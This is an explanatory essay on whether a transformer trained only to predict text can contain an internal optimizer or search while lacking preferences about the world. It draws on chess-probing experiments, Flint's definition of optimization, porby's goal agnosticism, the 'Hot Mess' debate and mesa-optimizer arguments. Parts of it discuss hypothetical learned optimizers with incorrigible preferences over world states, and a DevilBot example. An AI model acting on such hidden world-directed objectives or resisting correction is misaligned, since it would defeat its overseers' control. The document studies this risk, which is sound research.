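# Can a transformer trained only to predict contain an optimizer and still have no preferences about the world?

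## What does the question ask, and what must a reader know first?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, starts out as a predictor. Its developers take a neural network called a transformer, run it over a very large body of text, and adjust it until it gives high probability to whatever comes next. Further training usually follows. Some AI safety researchers worry that, during the prediction stage, a network might get good at prediction by running an optimizer inside itself, meaning a process that picks among options to hit a target. A system with a target might then act on the world to reach it. Whether the network contains an optimizer is a separate question from whether the optimizer's target has anything to do with the world.

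Chess is a small setting in which to study the problem. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained transformers only to predict the next character in 16 million human games, written as strings such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The training included neither the rules nor a reward for winning. The larger of the two networks still produced legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, which plays at a rating of roughly 1,300. In a sample of 100 games, every one had diverged from the training data by the tenth turn, so memorization does not explain these results. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) explains that prediction can lead to real play because a network has to track the board, follow the rules and learn some strategy to predict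 the actual next move correctly.

A network that predicts strong players well may have to work out good moves, but one of Karvonen's results suggests caution about concluding that it wants anyone to win. When games began from boards scrambled by 20 random moves, the larger network won only 16.7% of them. Karvonen then added to its internal activity a vector that marks the difference between high-rated and low-rated games, and the win rate rose to 43.2%. Karvonen tentatively suggests that the network predicted more weak play because 20 random moves look like the work of weak players. If that is right, the network could have produced better moves but gave them low probability because they were not the likeliest ones. A player who wanted to win would not do that. The network could still contain a search for moves, but the search would be for the move a particular kind of player would make.

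### From tokens to text

A transformer works on tokens, which are chunks of text: single characters in Karvonen's networks, usually words or pieces of words in larger ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens next. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, which travels up through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer adds its result to the vector and leaves the running total in place. That running total is the residual stream. It does no computing itself; later layers use it to pick up what earlier layers left there. For any one token,

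h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l),

where h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is what attention adds, and f(l) is what a feed-forward block adds. The feed-forward block works on each position separately.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads running in parallel. At the current position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key from that position and from every earlier one. The better a key matches, the more of its position's value vector the head copies into the current stream. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) illustrate this in *Where is the Mind?* with the words "Michael Jordan plays". One head carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The feed-forward blocks there combine the two names and add the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball, and a second head carries that fact to "plays". After the last layer, a final matrix turns the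 vector at "plays" into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, giving "basketball" a high probability.

One run through the layers is a forward pass, and its output is a probability distribution. To get text out of it, a separate piece of ordinary code samples a token, adds it to the input and runs the network again. Text that comes from repeating this many times is a rollout. The number of layers caps how many steps of computation can follow one another inside a single pass, whereas a rollout can go on for thousands of passes. (This is the standard published design. OpenAI has not disclosed the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes.)

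### What training rewards

Training scores the network on existing text. At each position the penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The penalty is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Gradient descent, the training algorithm, calculates how the penalty would change with each of the network's weights, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats. Accurate probabilities give the lowest average penalty. If players castle 60% of the time in some chess position, the network does best by giving castling a probability of 60%.

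During this training, the network's predictions have no effect on the text. Whatever it predicts for move 10, the game in the training data continues the same way. The pseudonymous writer porby argues in *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* that gradient descent would therefore push against distorting an early prediction to make later ones easier, because the distortion would raise the penalty at that position without reducing later penalties. The argument fails if developers instead use reinforcement learning to reward the network for its total number of correct predictions over an episode, with its own outputs feeding into what comes next. Steering towards predictable text would then increase its reward.

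The penalty on a later token also shapes what the network learns to compute at earlier positions, because attention heads at later positions draw on vectors from earlier ones. Training can therefore favour internal computation that prepares for later tokens, but it does not favour distorting the current prediction to improve later ones.

Gradient descent is an optimizer because it repeatedly changes the weights to lower a penalty. The network it produces may or may not be one. When a statistician fits a straight line to data by adjusting the slope until the error stops shrinking, the fitting procedure optimizes but the line does not. A trained transformer might be like the line, using a vast store of associations to produce answers without comparing options when it runs (amortised computation). Or its weights might carry out an optimization of their own, which would make the network a mesa-optimizer.

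Which of these a given network is depends on what counts as optimizing, and there are three definitions in play:

- An optimizing system, in Alex Flint's sense, moves from many starting states to a small set of target states and still gets there when something disturbs it on the way.
- A system with retargetable internal search considers options, scores them and selects by score, and a small change can give it a different target while the rest of the machinery stays intact.
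- A mesa-optimizer, as the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* uses the term, is a trained network that holds an explicit objective, a criterion represented inside it, and searches for what scores well on that criterion.

None of these restricts what the target is about. Nearly the same machinery could search for the winning move or for the move a tired club player would make.

### Mechanism, behaviour and incentive

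Much of the disagreement over predictors comes from switching between different kinds of description. A description by mechanism covers what the network computes between input and output. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, searches through sequences of moves and evaluates the resulting positions. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) cites a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without an external search program. That transformer might still carry out some form of search within its layers, but its record of wins cannot show whether it does.

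A behavioural description covers what the system does across many inputs, and goals are a convenient way to summarise it. If a mouse in a maze heads steadily for the cheese, we can predict its path well by saying that it wants the cheese. But Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) show in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that if there is no cheese, every route is equally good, so even random wandering perfectly fits the hypothesis that the mouse is seeking cheese.

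Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that a lack of skill can also look like a lack of a goal. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose training went well beyond prediction, navigate small grids towards a goal square. In one version, they left a key on the grid with no door for it to open. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. These counts could equally reflect a preference for keys or a pattern learned from text, since in most text about keys and doors somebody fetches the key.

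Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that such measures only show how well a formal model fits a system. They may be right about goals in general, but we can still check for something narrower, such as incentives.

A description by incentive covers whether the system could do better, by whatever measure fits it, by changing the world. porby separates "a desire to predict well" from "being the machinery of a good predictor", and gives a usable test for predictors, which is whether the network makes predictions that improve its later predictions. If it does, it is using its output to influence what happens next. A network that predicts each token as accurately as it can, regardless of what follows, has no use for that influence.

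### What "goal agnostic" means

porby's name for a system without such preferences is goal agnostic, and the definition has two parts.

One part requires that a randomly drawn sample of the system's behaviour have only a negligible probability of amounting to a dangerously capable optimizer with incorrigible preferences (ones that resist correction) over states of the external world. "Negligible" here means closer to the chance of guessing a block of text from its SHA-256 hash (a short digital fingerprint) than to 0.1%.

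The other part is that it must be impossible to describe the system as having unconditional preferences about the external world, meaning preferences that hold whatever the input is. The best description must be a VNM-coherent agent whose utility function has positive terms only for "the conditional mapping of input to output". A VNM-coherent (von Neumann-Morgenstern) agent is one whose choices are consistent enough to count as maximising expected utility. Here, utility attaches only to giving a particular output for a particular input, and not to anything that happens after the output leaves the system. porby argues that the system has no default incentive to act on anything else, since it already has complete control over its output.

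A hypothetical machine shows why the definition needs both parts. The machine is a box containing two programs and a switch that selects which one runs. InertBot does nothing, and DevilBot produces whatever leads to the worst outcomes. The box has no unconditional preferences, because its behavior depends on the switch. But a random setting selects DevilBot half the time, so the box fails the condition on samples. In porby's picture, a language model is more like a box whose switch has 10^500 positions, one of which selects DevilBot.

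porby counts a system as goal agnostic only if no description in terms of unconditional preferences about the world fits it. Having a utility function over inputs and outputs is not enough. porby accepts that one can write such a function for anything, including a human, so that test alone would be too easy to meet. The stricter requirement makes goal agnosticism easier to refute than to confirm. porby concedes that small experiments cannot prove that future models are goal agnostic, but says evidence that a present model is not would be "a huge update".

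porby's definition concerns behaviour and incentives, and doesn't restrict a network's internal mechanism. porby thinks that strong goal-agnostic predictors almost certainly run optimization processes internally as part of making predictions. So in principle, a network could meet both porby's definition and a mechanistic definition of an optimizer.

### Which system?

The answer can also depend on whether the question is about a single forward pass, a rollout, or a larger system that includes the network, and a conclusion about one does not carry over to the others. A single forward pass of Karvonen's network produces probabilities for 32 characters. A rollout can produce a whole game in which White's moves lead to checkmate. If we add an opponent, software that turns text into moves, and a person who bets on the result, the combined system has effects in the world that no single pass has.

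In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, porby applies this to instrumental behaviour, meaning steps taken to serve a further goal. A rollout can contain such behaviour when its text features a character with plans, even if the model does not share the character's goals.

Philosophers meet the same difficulty when they ask which part of a language model, if any, could be a mind. Beckmann and Butlin discuss the model, the hardware, and the model as it runs through one conversation. The philosopher Jonathan Birch holds that successive forward passes have too little in common for anything except the transcript and the weights to persist across them. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention connects the passes richly. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, they count 64,000 links from earlier positions to the prediction at the 101st token. The links matter less here than that number suggests,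 because the text and the weights fix all the stored vectors that attention reads, and a fresh run over the same text would rebuild them.

### Looking inside

Claims about mechanism need evidence from inside the network, and researchers start with probes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from the network's internal activity. Karvonen trained one for each square of the board at each layer. Each probe took the 512 numbers in the residual stream and classified the square as empty or as holding one of six kinds of piece in either colour, which makes 13 possibilities. On games the network had never processed, the best probes classified squares correctly 99.6% of the time.

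Probes on an untrained network with random weights scored 74.7%, so some of the accuracy on the trained network evidently comes from the probe and from regularities in chess games. Even the rest shows only that the information is present, because the network might compute the board position and never use it.

A causal intervention tests whether a network uses a representation by changing its internal activity and checking whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted from the residual stream the vector that the probe associated with that piece on that square. The text of the game stayed the same. If the network relied on its internal board, its next moves should be legal on a board without the piece. With the intervention, 92% of them were, against 40.5% without it. The edit also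 blurred the network's record of other pawns, but the increase is hard to explain unless the internal board helps to choose the move.

Researchers can also intervene by ablation, which means removing a component and measuring what changes. Litman did this with Maia-3, a transformer that imitates human chess players and takes the player's rating as an input. Litman removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn, at ratings from 700 to 2,500. The heads that mattered for a knight fork (one move that attacks two pieces) were on average 0.88 layers deeper at the top rating than at the bottom, although the weights were the same. A mechanism found with one input may therefore be partly elsewhere in the model with another.

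A network can represent the board internally without searching. To show that it searches, an experimenter would have to find the options it compares and the scores it gives them, then change a score and see the choice change with it.

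## Is a predictor a system that returns to a target when disturbed?

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimization by where a system ends up, regardless of what it computes on the way. An optimizing system tends to move from any state in a large set, the basin of attraction, to a small target set, even when something disturbs it. For example, a ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if a push changes its route, and it does this without a plan or a representation of the valley floor.

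### A program that recovers from interference

Flint works through a short program that calculates the square root of two. The program holds a running estimate, x, which starts at 1, and a penalty that is zero when x² equals 2:

f(x) = (x² − 2)².

The slope of the penalty is 4x(x² − 2). On each loop, the program subtracts 0.001 times the slope from x, and it stops when the slope is almost zero. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the first step moves x to 1.004. After about 1,300 steps, x settles at 1.41421356.

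Suppose someone pauses the program, overwrites the estimate with 3 and lets it continue. The slope at 3 is 84, so the next step takes x to 2.916, and the program eventually descends to the same answer as before. Most software recovers less well from this kind of change. If someone overwrites a variable that a web server is using, the server will probably crash or send back the wrong page.

The state here is the value of the estimate, the target set contains only the square root of two, and the basin is the set of starting values from which the program reaches it. Some starting values fail, although Flint says that any number will do. At 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops at once with the wrong answer. From −1 it goes to minus the square root of two. From 100, the next estimate is about −3,899 and the one after that is far larger. Every starting value from just above 0 to about 15.87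 works, but just beyond that the first step takes the estimate below zero and it settles on the wrong root. The example still works, because Flint expects every basin to have an edge, but somebody has to find out where that edge is.

Billiard balls rolling around a table also come to rest eventually, but if someone moves one while they are rolling, they stop in a different arrangement, and nothing draws them back to the one they would have reached. Flint therefore doesn't count the table as an optimizing system. He also excludes the bottle cap, which Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, had used to show that some definitions of optimization are too broad, since a cap keeps water in a small part of the space it could otherwise occupy. Flint replies that the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule placed outside has no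 tendency to go back in.

Optimization in this sense comes in degrees. Flint measures a system's robustness by how many things one can disturb, and how severely, before the system stops moving toward its target. Adding a robot designed to get the ball to the valley floor makes the system more robust in some ways, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. The robot also makes the system more fragile in other ways, because changing a single bit in its memory might disable it.

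Another measure, duality, is the extent to which we can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part that it acts on. A robot moving a vase divides neatly into the two. A tree doesn't: it grows back towards full size after losing a branch, but no one part of it is responsible for the rest. (Flint also asks whether a tiny change could give a system a new target.)

### An ordinary attractor

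Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how states change over time, calls a target set like this an attractor, and Flint acknowledges the connection. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, argues in a review published below the essay that the words about disturbance are therefore redundant. If a disturbance leaves the system inside the basin, the system will head for the target just as it would have if it had started from its new position. This holds as long as the disturbance changes only the state and not the rules. When it holds, an experimenter can learn about recovery by trying many starting points.

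Kosoy's more serious complaint is that the definition leaves out learning. On Kosoy's account, an agent can steer towards an outcome in a class of worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in, which a rolling ball can't do. Kosoy argues that if being an optimizing system is what makes AI dangerous, then bacteria in a pandemic and runaway global warming belong in the same category, though they are different risks and need different solutions.

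Flint has accepted that, in a similar case, a black hole that gathers up the matter around it counts as an optimizing system, and concedes that the definition is therefore not yet a good account of agency. *Defining optimization*, a page by researchers in agent foundations (the theory of what agents are), also counts attractors as optimizers, but treats agents as the more interesting class. According to the page, the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system.

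Another proposal was to replace the target set with a ranking of states from worse to better. That would cover someone who wants to travel as fast as possible and so never arrives at a final state. Flint worried that some ranking would fit whatever a system does, so everything would count as an optimizer. porby faces the same problem with utility functions over inputs and outputs. Flint wanted to keep the idea of a system that gets back on track after a push, because a system can fail to do that.

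To look for this in a predictor, we have to decide what the state is and what would count as a push. The answers depend on which unit we have in mind:

| Unit | State | Basin to test | Possible target set | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | The vectors in the residual stream | Vectors that different inputs or edits produce | Vectors that lead to a particular prediction | Editing the vectors, or removing a layer |
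| Rollout | The text so far | A range of opening texts | Texts that reach a certain point, such as checkmate by White | Rewriting some of the text and letting sampling continue |
| Network with people and software | The text and the things it affects | Situations in which the people and software can still work | A state of affairs, such as a finished house | Undoing some of the work |

### A forward pass

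Flint gives a face-recognition network as an example of an AI system that is not an optimizing system. The network is feed-forward, meaning information passes from input to output without looping back. A transformer's forward pass is also feed-forward, so it should not count as an optimizing system either, but Flint gives no argument for the classification.

However, NicholasKees and janus (2022) point out in *Searching for Search* that an image classifier starts from a huge range of possible images, with noise and irrelevant detail, and narrows them layer by layer to a confident answer about one class. This resembles a system moving from a wide basin of starting states to a small target set. But they doubt that this is the kind of optimization people worry about when they discuss optimizers inside networks.

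Even a trivial program can narrow its possible states. A program that sets a variable to zero takes every starting value to the same final value, and we could make its basin as large as we like by giving it more variables to set to zero. The classifier sends cat pictures and dog pictures to different answers, so its basin depends on which target we choose. If the target is any confident answer, nearly every clear picture lies in the basin, but so would nearly every input to any decisive classifier. If the target is "cat", the dog pictures lie outside the basin. We learn more by disturbing the network partway through its computation.

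The residual stream makes recovery possible, though not automatic. Suppose an experimenter adds a vector d after some layer. Each later layer adds its own output to the running total, so the final vector becomes

h′(L) = h(L) + d + c,

where h(L) is the vector the network would have reached without the interference, and c is the change in what the later layers add. To get back to h(L), the later layers would have to make c equal to −d. A partial correction could still restore the prediction, because the final matrix may ignore some of the difference.

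When Karvonen erased a piece from the chess network's internal board, the later layers did not restore the original prediction, and most of the network's moves fitted the altered board. This was a demanding test because Karvonen had designed the edit to match the way the network stores pieces. Random noise of the same size might have little effect on the network's moves.

Interpretability researchers call it self-repair when later layers partly compensate for the removal of an earlier component. A network that did this reliably would meet Flint's definition for that kind of disturbance. But it would return to whatever prediction it was already going to make, which depends entirely on the input. It could do this by keeping the same information in several places, without comparing any options. It would also have less time to recover than the square-root program, which can run for another thousand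 steps after an interruption. A 96-layer network disturbed after layer 90 has only six layers left.

A forward pass could still optimize in a sense that Flint's definition misses. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that the definition requires a process that unfolds over time, but some optimizers calculate the answer directly. For instance, to find where x² − 6x is smallest, a program can calculate the slope, 2x − 6, set it to zero and solve for x = 3. The program has no running estimate that moves towards 3, so we can't change the estimate and see whether it returns.

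Flint asked why it should be a problem for the definition to involve time. Wentworth answered that people usually state an optimization problem as finding the x that minimizes a function, without mentioning time. The computer still passes from a starting state to a final one, but if someone changes the 6 to an 8 in the middle of the calculation, the program gives 4 and never corrects itself. It therefore isn't an optimizing system by the disturbance test, even though it solves an optimization problem exactly.

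Wentworth added that a method that solves the whole problem in one go may use repeated correction on smaller problems inside it, and the targets of those smaller problems need not match the target of the whole. In a network with many layers, an experimenter might therefore find a few layers that converge on some intermediate quantity and still know little about what the network as a whole is doing.

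Flint's conclusion about feed-forward networks therefore seems right in general, though there may be exceptions for particular inputs and disturbances. If a forward pass has a target in this sense, the target lies in its activations, because the pass ends with a probability distribution, before it has affected the text or the world. A pass that fails Flint's test might still evaluate options and select one.

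### A rollout

A rollout can run for much longer, and it's easy to disturb, because anyone can edit the text and let sampling continue. The text so far serves as the running estimate, but the network adds to it without revising it, so a mistake stays in the input for every later pass. Recovery therefore means reaching the target despite the mistake, as when a chess player blunders and still wins.

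Karvonen's games from scrambled boards allow a rough test of this. If the target is a win, most of those boards lie outside the basin, since the network seldom won from them. Lack of ability explains only part of the drop, because adding the vector for high-rated play made up more than half of it. The random moves seem to have changed where the rollout was heading. A system with a firm target would have changed its route and kept its destination. (Strictly speaking, these games already involve a larger system than the rollout, since Stockfish supplied the other side's moves.)

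Less interesting targets may be easier to reach, such as the repeated phrases that language models sometimes get stuck on. If we take the state to be the latest stretch of text, a stable repetition is a limit cycle (an attractor made of a loop of states), which Flint's definition covers. An experimenter could test a particular case by interrupting the repetition with an unrelated sentence and seeing whether the phrase comes back. If it did, the rollout would be an optimizing system in the same limited sense as the program that keeps setting a variable to zero. Its target would be a piece of text, and the loop would run the same way whether or not anyone read it.

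### Transformers trained to imitate an optimizer

In one experiment the rollouts ought to have a target, because the training data recorded an optimizer at work. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wrote an optimizer by hand and had it minimise

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b).

This function describes a bowl in several dimensions with its lowest point at b. The matrix A makes the bowl 50 times more sharply curved in one direction than in another, so the steepest way down often doesn't point straight at b. The optimizer started from many random points and took fixed-length steps in the steepest downhill direction. The researchers wrote out each position and the step that followed it in digits and signs. They then used ordinary next-token prediction to train transformers of several sizes to predict the step from the position, with no reward for reaching b.

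After training, each network received a position and predicted a step, and the position after that step became its next input. In Flint's terms, the state is x, the basin includes the random starting points, and the target set is a small region around b, since steps of a fixed length will usually overshoot the exact minimum. The networks' own errors pushed x off course, because a wrong step leads to a position that the original optimizer would not have reached. The researchers didn't disturb x themselves during a run. By Kosoy's argument, a network that succeeds from many starting points will also recover if someone moves it to one of them, because each step depends on the current position.

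The larger networks got closer to the minimum, while the smaller ones followed the optimizer's path for a while and then stalled. So training on prediction alone can produce rollouts that move toward a target from many starting points, at least when the sequences in the training text do the same. The target here is a position that exists only as numbers in the text.

How firmly the networks head for it is harder to tell. Hägele and colleagues repeat the runs and split the error into two parts:

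error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one, and variance is how widely the runs scatter around their average. Error-incoherence, the researchers' main measure, is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It rose as the rollouts went on, for networks of every size. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster with size. The researchers conclude that the networks learn the correct objective faster than they learn to follow it consistently over many steps.

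A good optimizer can have high error-incoherence too. If a larger network reduces bias² from 0.9 to 0.01 and variance from 0.1 to 0.04, the total error drops from 1 to 0.05, while error-incoherence rises from 10% to 80%. The larger network has still improved by Flint's criterion, which is whether the runs finish in a region that is small compared with the one they started from.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, makes a similar criticism and notes that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as extremely coherent. RobertM also objects to how Hägele and colleagues interpret bias. They associate it with pursuing a wrong goal, but the small networks missed the minimum because they couldn't follow the optimizer, and nothing suggests they were heading for some other point.

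Hägele and colleagues also claim, more broadly, that language models before reinforcement learning are "dynamical systems, but not optimizers", and that they have to be trained to act as optimizers. Under Flint's definition, a system can be both, since an optimizing system is a dynamical system with an attractor. We still need to find out which attractors a given model has.

They support the claim by arguing that systems that optimize a fixed loss have measure zero among all dynamical systems, which means, roughly, that a system picked at random has no chance of being one. RobertM responds with a rebuttal written by Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models. The rebuttal is that systems that produce grammatical English also have measure zero, and training doesn't pick systems at random.

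The measure-zero argument is also weak because it depends on fixing one exact target. If someone reshapes a valley slightly, a ball still rolls to the bottom, which is now in a slightly different place. A random system is extremely unlikely to have an attractor exactly at the minimum of a loss chosen beforehand, but it is much more likely to have one somewhere.

The paper's other measurements come from models whose training went well beyond prediction, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. For most tasks, Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each question. The longer a model reasoned, the larger the share of its error that came from inconsistency. To check whether harder questions fully explained this, they split each question's answers into those with shorter and longer reasoning. Accuracy was similar in the two groups,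 but the share of error from inconsistency was substantially higher in the group with longer reasoning.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) suggests that the scatter could come from the questions rather than the models. For many questions, a short chain of plausible reasoning can justify only a few of the possible answers, while a long chain can justify more. The results for model size are also mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and higher error-incoherence on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues call the trend on the hardest questions noisy, and RobertM thinks it looks like noise.

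The team replied below RobertM's post and accepted some of the criticism. They agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and said that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. A revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* replaces "incoherence", the term used in the conference abstract, with "error-incoherence".

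When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. They remark that variance usually builds up over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it. Here the averaging corrected it, but ordinary code outside the model did the averaging. Whether a network trained only to predict general text corrects its own course in a rollout is still an open question, because these experiments tested either heavily trained models or small networks that had learned from an optimizer's records.

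### The network as part of something larger

Once people or software act on a rollout, the state can include things in the world. Flint imagines a building crew sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a wall overnight, the crew builds another the next day. If the crew also uses a predictor to draft its lists of materials, the whole system still moves towards a finished house and replaces a missing wall. That system therefore has a target in the world, and the predictor is part of the system.

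It doesn't follow that the predictor is aiming at a house. Filan raised a similar puzzle by asking whether a person's liver is optimizing for income, since a person who works to make money would have to stop if their liver failed. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that asking which part does the optimizing has no answer in general. Filan thinks the question does have an answer, which is that the liver keeps the body stable but doesn't optimize the person's income.

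For a predictor, we can sometimes improve on Flint's general answer by separating the parts and disturbing the system again. The crew can write its own lists and keep building without the predictor. If the crew is gone, nobody will replace the wall, even though the predictor can still produce lists. The people therefore account for most of the recovery, even if the predictor makes them faster.

The division is less clear when software takes the place of the people. A small program might give a predictor a task, ask for the next action, carry it out and add the result to the text. The program couldn't complete the task by itself, and the predictor couldn't act, but together they might keep restoring some state of the world after someone disturbs it. Most of the ability would come from the predictor, while the target could come entirely from the task description. An experimenter could check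 this by changing the description partway through. If the actions then served the new task, the description was setting the target. If they kept restoring the old state, and nothing left in the text explained why, the experimenter would have reason to look for a target inside the predictor.

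## What counts as internal search, and can a fixed number of layers do it?

Flint's definition doesn't specify how a system reaches its target, so we can't use it to determine whether a predictor compares options before it answers. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans, policies or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

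The search part of this definition requires options, scores for the options, and a selection that depends on the scores. A chess program lists the legal moves, estimates how good the position after each one would be, and plays the move with the highest estimate. A table that pairs every position with a move could play the same games, but it would contain no rejected moves and no scores. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues classify a system as an optimizer by its internal structure, which behaviour alone can't establish. They exclude the bottle cap because its designer did the searching and the cap itself runs no optimization algorithm.

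Every language model comes close to meeting the search clause in a trivial way, since its last layer scores every token in the vocabulary, but a step outside the network picks one. The harder question is whether the layers compare anything, such as moves, plans or possible continuations, while computing those scores. Evan Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that if they do, the criterion they select by has become "an objective of sorts".

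### Comparing, steering and recalling

Alignment researcher Abram Demski objected that the definition covers only one of two things people call optimization. In *Selection vs Control*, he describes a selection process as one that can try options, get a score for each, and keep only its final choice. Simulated annealing, a standard method for solving hard optimization problems, works like this. A control process, such as a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile, gets a single run. The missile reads its sensors and adjusts its course, and every adjustment counts because it can't go back and try another path.

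A controller can search internally for its next action. A chess program is a controller because it has one chance at the real game, but it chooses each move by comparing many. Demski thinks searching internally is the best way we know to build a powerful controller. He also warns that a controller might optimize powerfully for the wrong thing without comparing any options, so a lack of internal search would not be enough to make a network safe.

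Beren Millidge draws a different line in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, based on when the work happens. A direct optimizer takes a problem x when it arrives and looks for the solution y with the highest score S:

y* = argmax over y of S(x, y).

An amortised optimizer does its work beforehand. Training takes many past problems xᵢ with their solutions yᵢ and finds the weights θ that reproduce those solutions best:

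θ* = argmin over θ of Σ loss(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ).

After that, answering a new problem only requires calculating f(x; θ*). Prediction training has this second form, with the text so far as the problem and the next token as the solution. With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best chess move, while an amortised one would still match the moves in its data, including the blunders.

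The two distinctions can classify the same program differently. For example, a program might find the lowest point of x² − 6x by setting the slope to zero. It never tries out a value of x, so it would not count as selection on Demski's account. But it works out the answer when it is given the problem, so it is direct on Millidge's account. If a network ran a calculation like that, an experimenter looking for rejected options would find none.

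Millidge frames the question of whether a predictor contains a mesa-optimizer as whether training an amortised function tends to build a direct optimizer inside it. It might, because solving a problem may sometimes be the best way to predict its solution.

### Why a predictor might learn to search

The main argument for internal search is compression. NicholasKees and janus give the example of a book of the best chess openings. A much shorter program could, in principle, find the same openings by looking ahead through the consequences of moves. If training favours compact solutions, it should favour the program over the book.

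Hubinger and colleagues apply the argument to a single maze. Writing down a route with 20,000 left-or-right turns takes 20,000 bits, or 2,500 bytes. A program that can solve any maze may need only a few hundred bytes, however long the route is. So a training process that strongly favoured short descriptions might produce a general maze solver even if the training data contained only one maze.

They also have an argument from variety, which they put into a toy model. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining options, so picking one option out of eight takes three bits. Suppose training has P bits to spend, and the network will face N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Building a network that can do x bits of its own optimization when it runs costs f(x). Training spreads what is left over the N situations, so each one gets

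(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is 10x². With 20 kinds of situation, the best choice is x = 1, and training supplies another 499.5 bits for each situation. With 400 kinds, the best choice is x = 20, and training supplies only 15 bits, so most of the optimization now happens at run time. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions. One that matters a lot for transformers is that x has a ceiling, because a network can do only so much computation in one run.

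Training on text about people may also push a model toward internal search. People often choose among options, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system able to reason about this could reuse the same machinery to optimize. Predicting someone's decision might even require running something like their judgment, including their motives.

### Why training might prefer something else

Short programs can be extremely slow. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) uses the example of bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average for a list of ten items. Human programmers like short programs because their time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the weights of a computation whose size is already fixed, which the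 post illustrates with 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Any steps, arithmetic or memory used to compare options can't also be used for a better set of learned rules.

Hubinger and colleagues accept part of this. They expect a penalty on description length to favour mesa-optimizers and a penalty on running time to work against them. They also conjecture that neither the shallowest nor the smallest circuit for a task can be a mesa-optimizer. The two sides disagree about which of these penalties gradient descent resembles.

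A commenter on the 2022 post argued that simpler behaviours take up more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to find them. The post's author replied that gradient descent seems to find functions with a low norm (a measure of a function's size), which don't necessarily have short descriptions. They didn't resolve the disagreement, and it's hard to see how they could have without measurements on real networks.

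The post allows that a network might search where there are few shortcuts, such as in randomly generated mazes. It also allows for mixtures. For example, a network that starts from a very good guess and improves it with five steps of gradient descent does some search, but most of the optimization went into producing the guess.

NicholasKees and janus add two objections that are specific to transformers. The number of layers limits how many steps can run in sequence, and each layer has its own weights. An ordinary program can call the same function many times, but if a transformer needs a function at layer 10 and again at layer 20, training has to build it twice. This weakens the compression argument considerably, because a search loop that takes a few lines of Python becomes much longer when every pass needs its own code.

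### Eight options and one scoring circuit

Suppose a network has to choose the best of eight options, and the circuit for scoring one option uses a million weights across four layers. The resources needed to score all eight depend on where in the text the network does the scoring.

At a single token position, each layer's weights act once on that position's vector. To score all eight options there at the same time, the network needs eight copies of the circuit, each reading a different part of the vector, for a total of eight million weights. Scoring the options one after another would still take eight copies, because later layers have different weights, and it would also take 32 layers.

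If the eight options sit at different positions, one copy of the scoring weights is enough, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. It can score all eight in parallel with a million weights and four layers. Attention can then bring the scores together at a later position, where three rounds of pairwise comparison find the largest.

Eight copies would fit in a network with 70 billion weights, but looking several moves ahead is much harder. If every chess position offers 30 moves, there are 810,000 sequences of four moves, and a separate circuit for each would take 810 billion weights. The network would have to discard nearly all the sequences early, using a learned estimate of which moves are worth examining.

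Spreading the work over positions only helps if the network has the scoring criterion by the time it processes the options, because a position can't use anything that comes later in the text. If the question comes after the list, the network has to do the scoring in the remaining positions.

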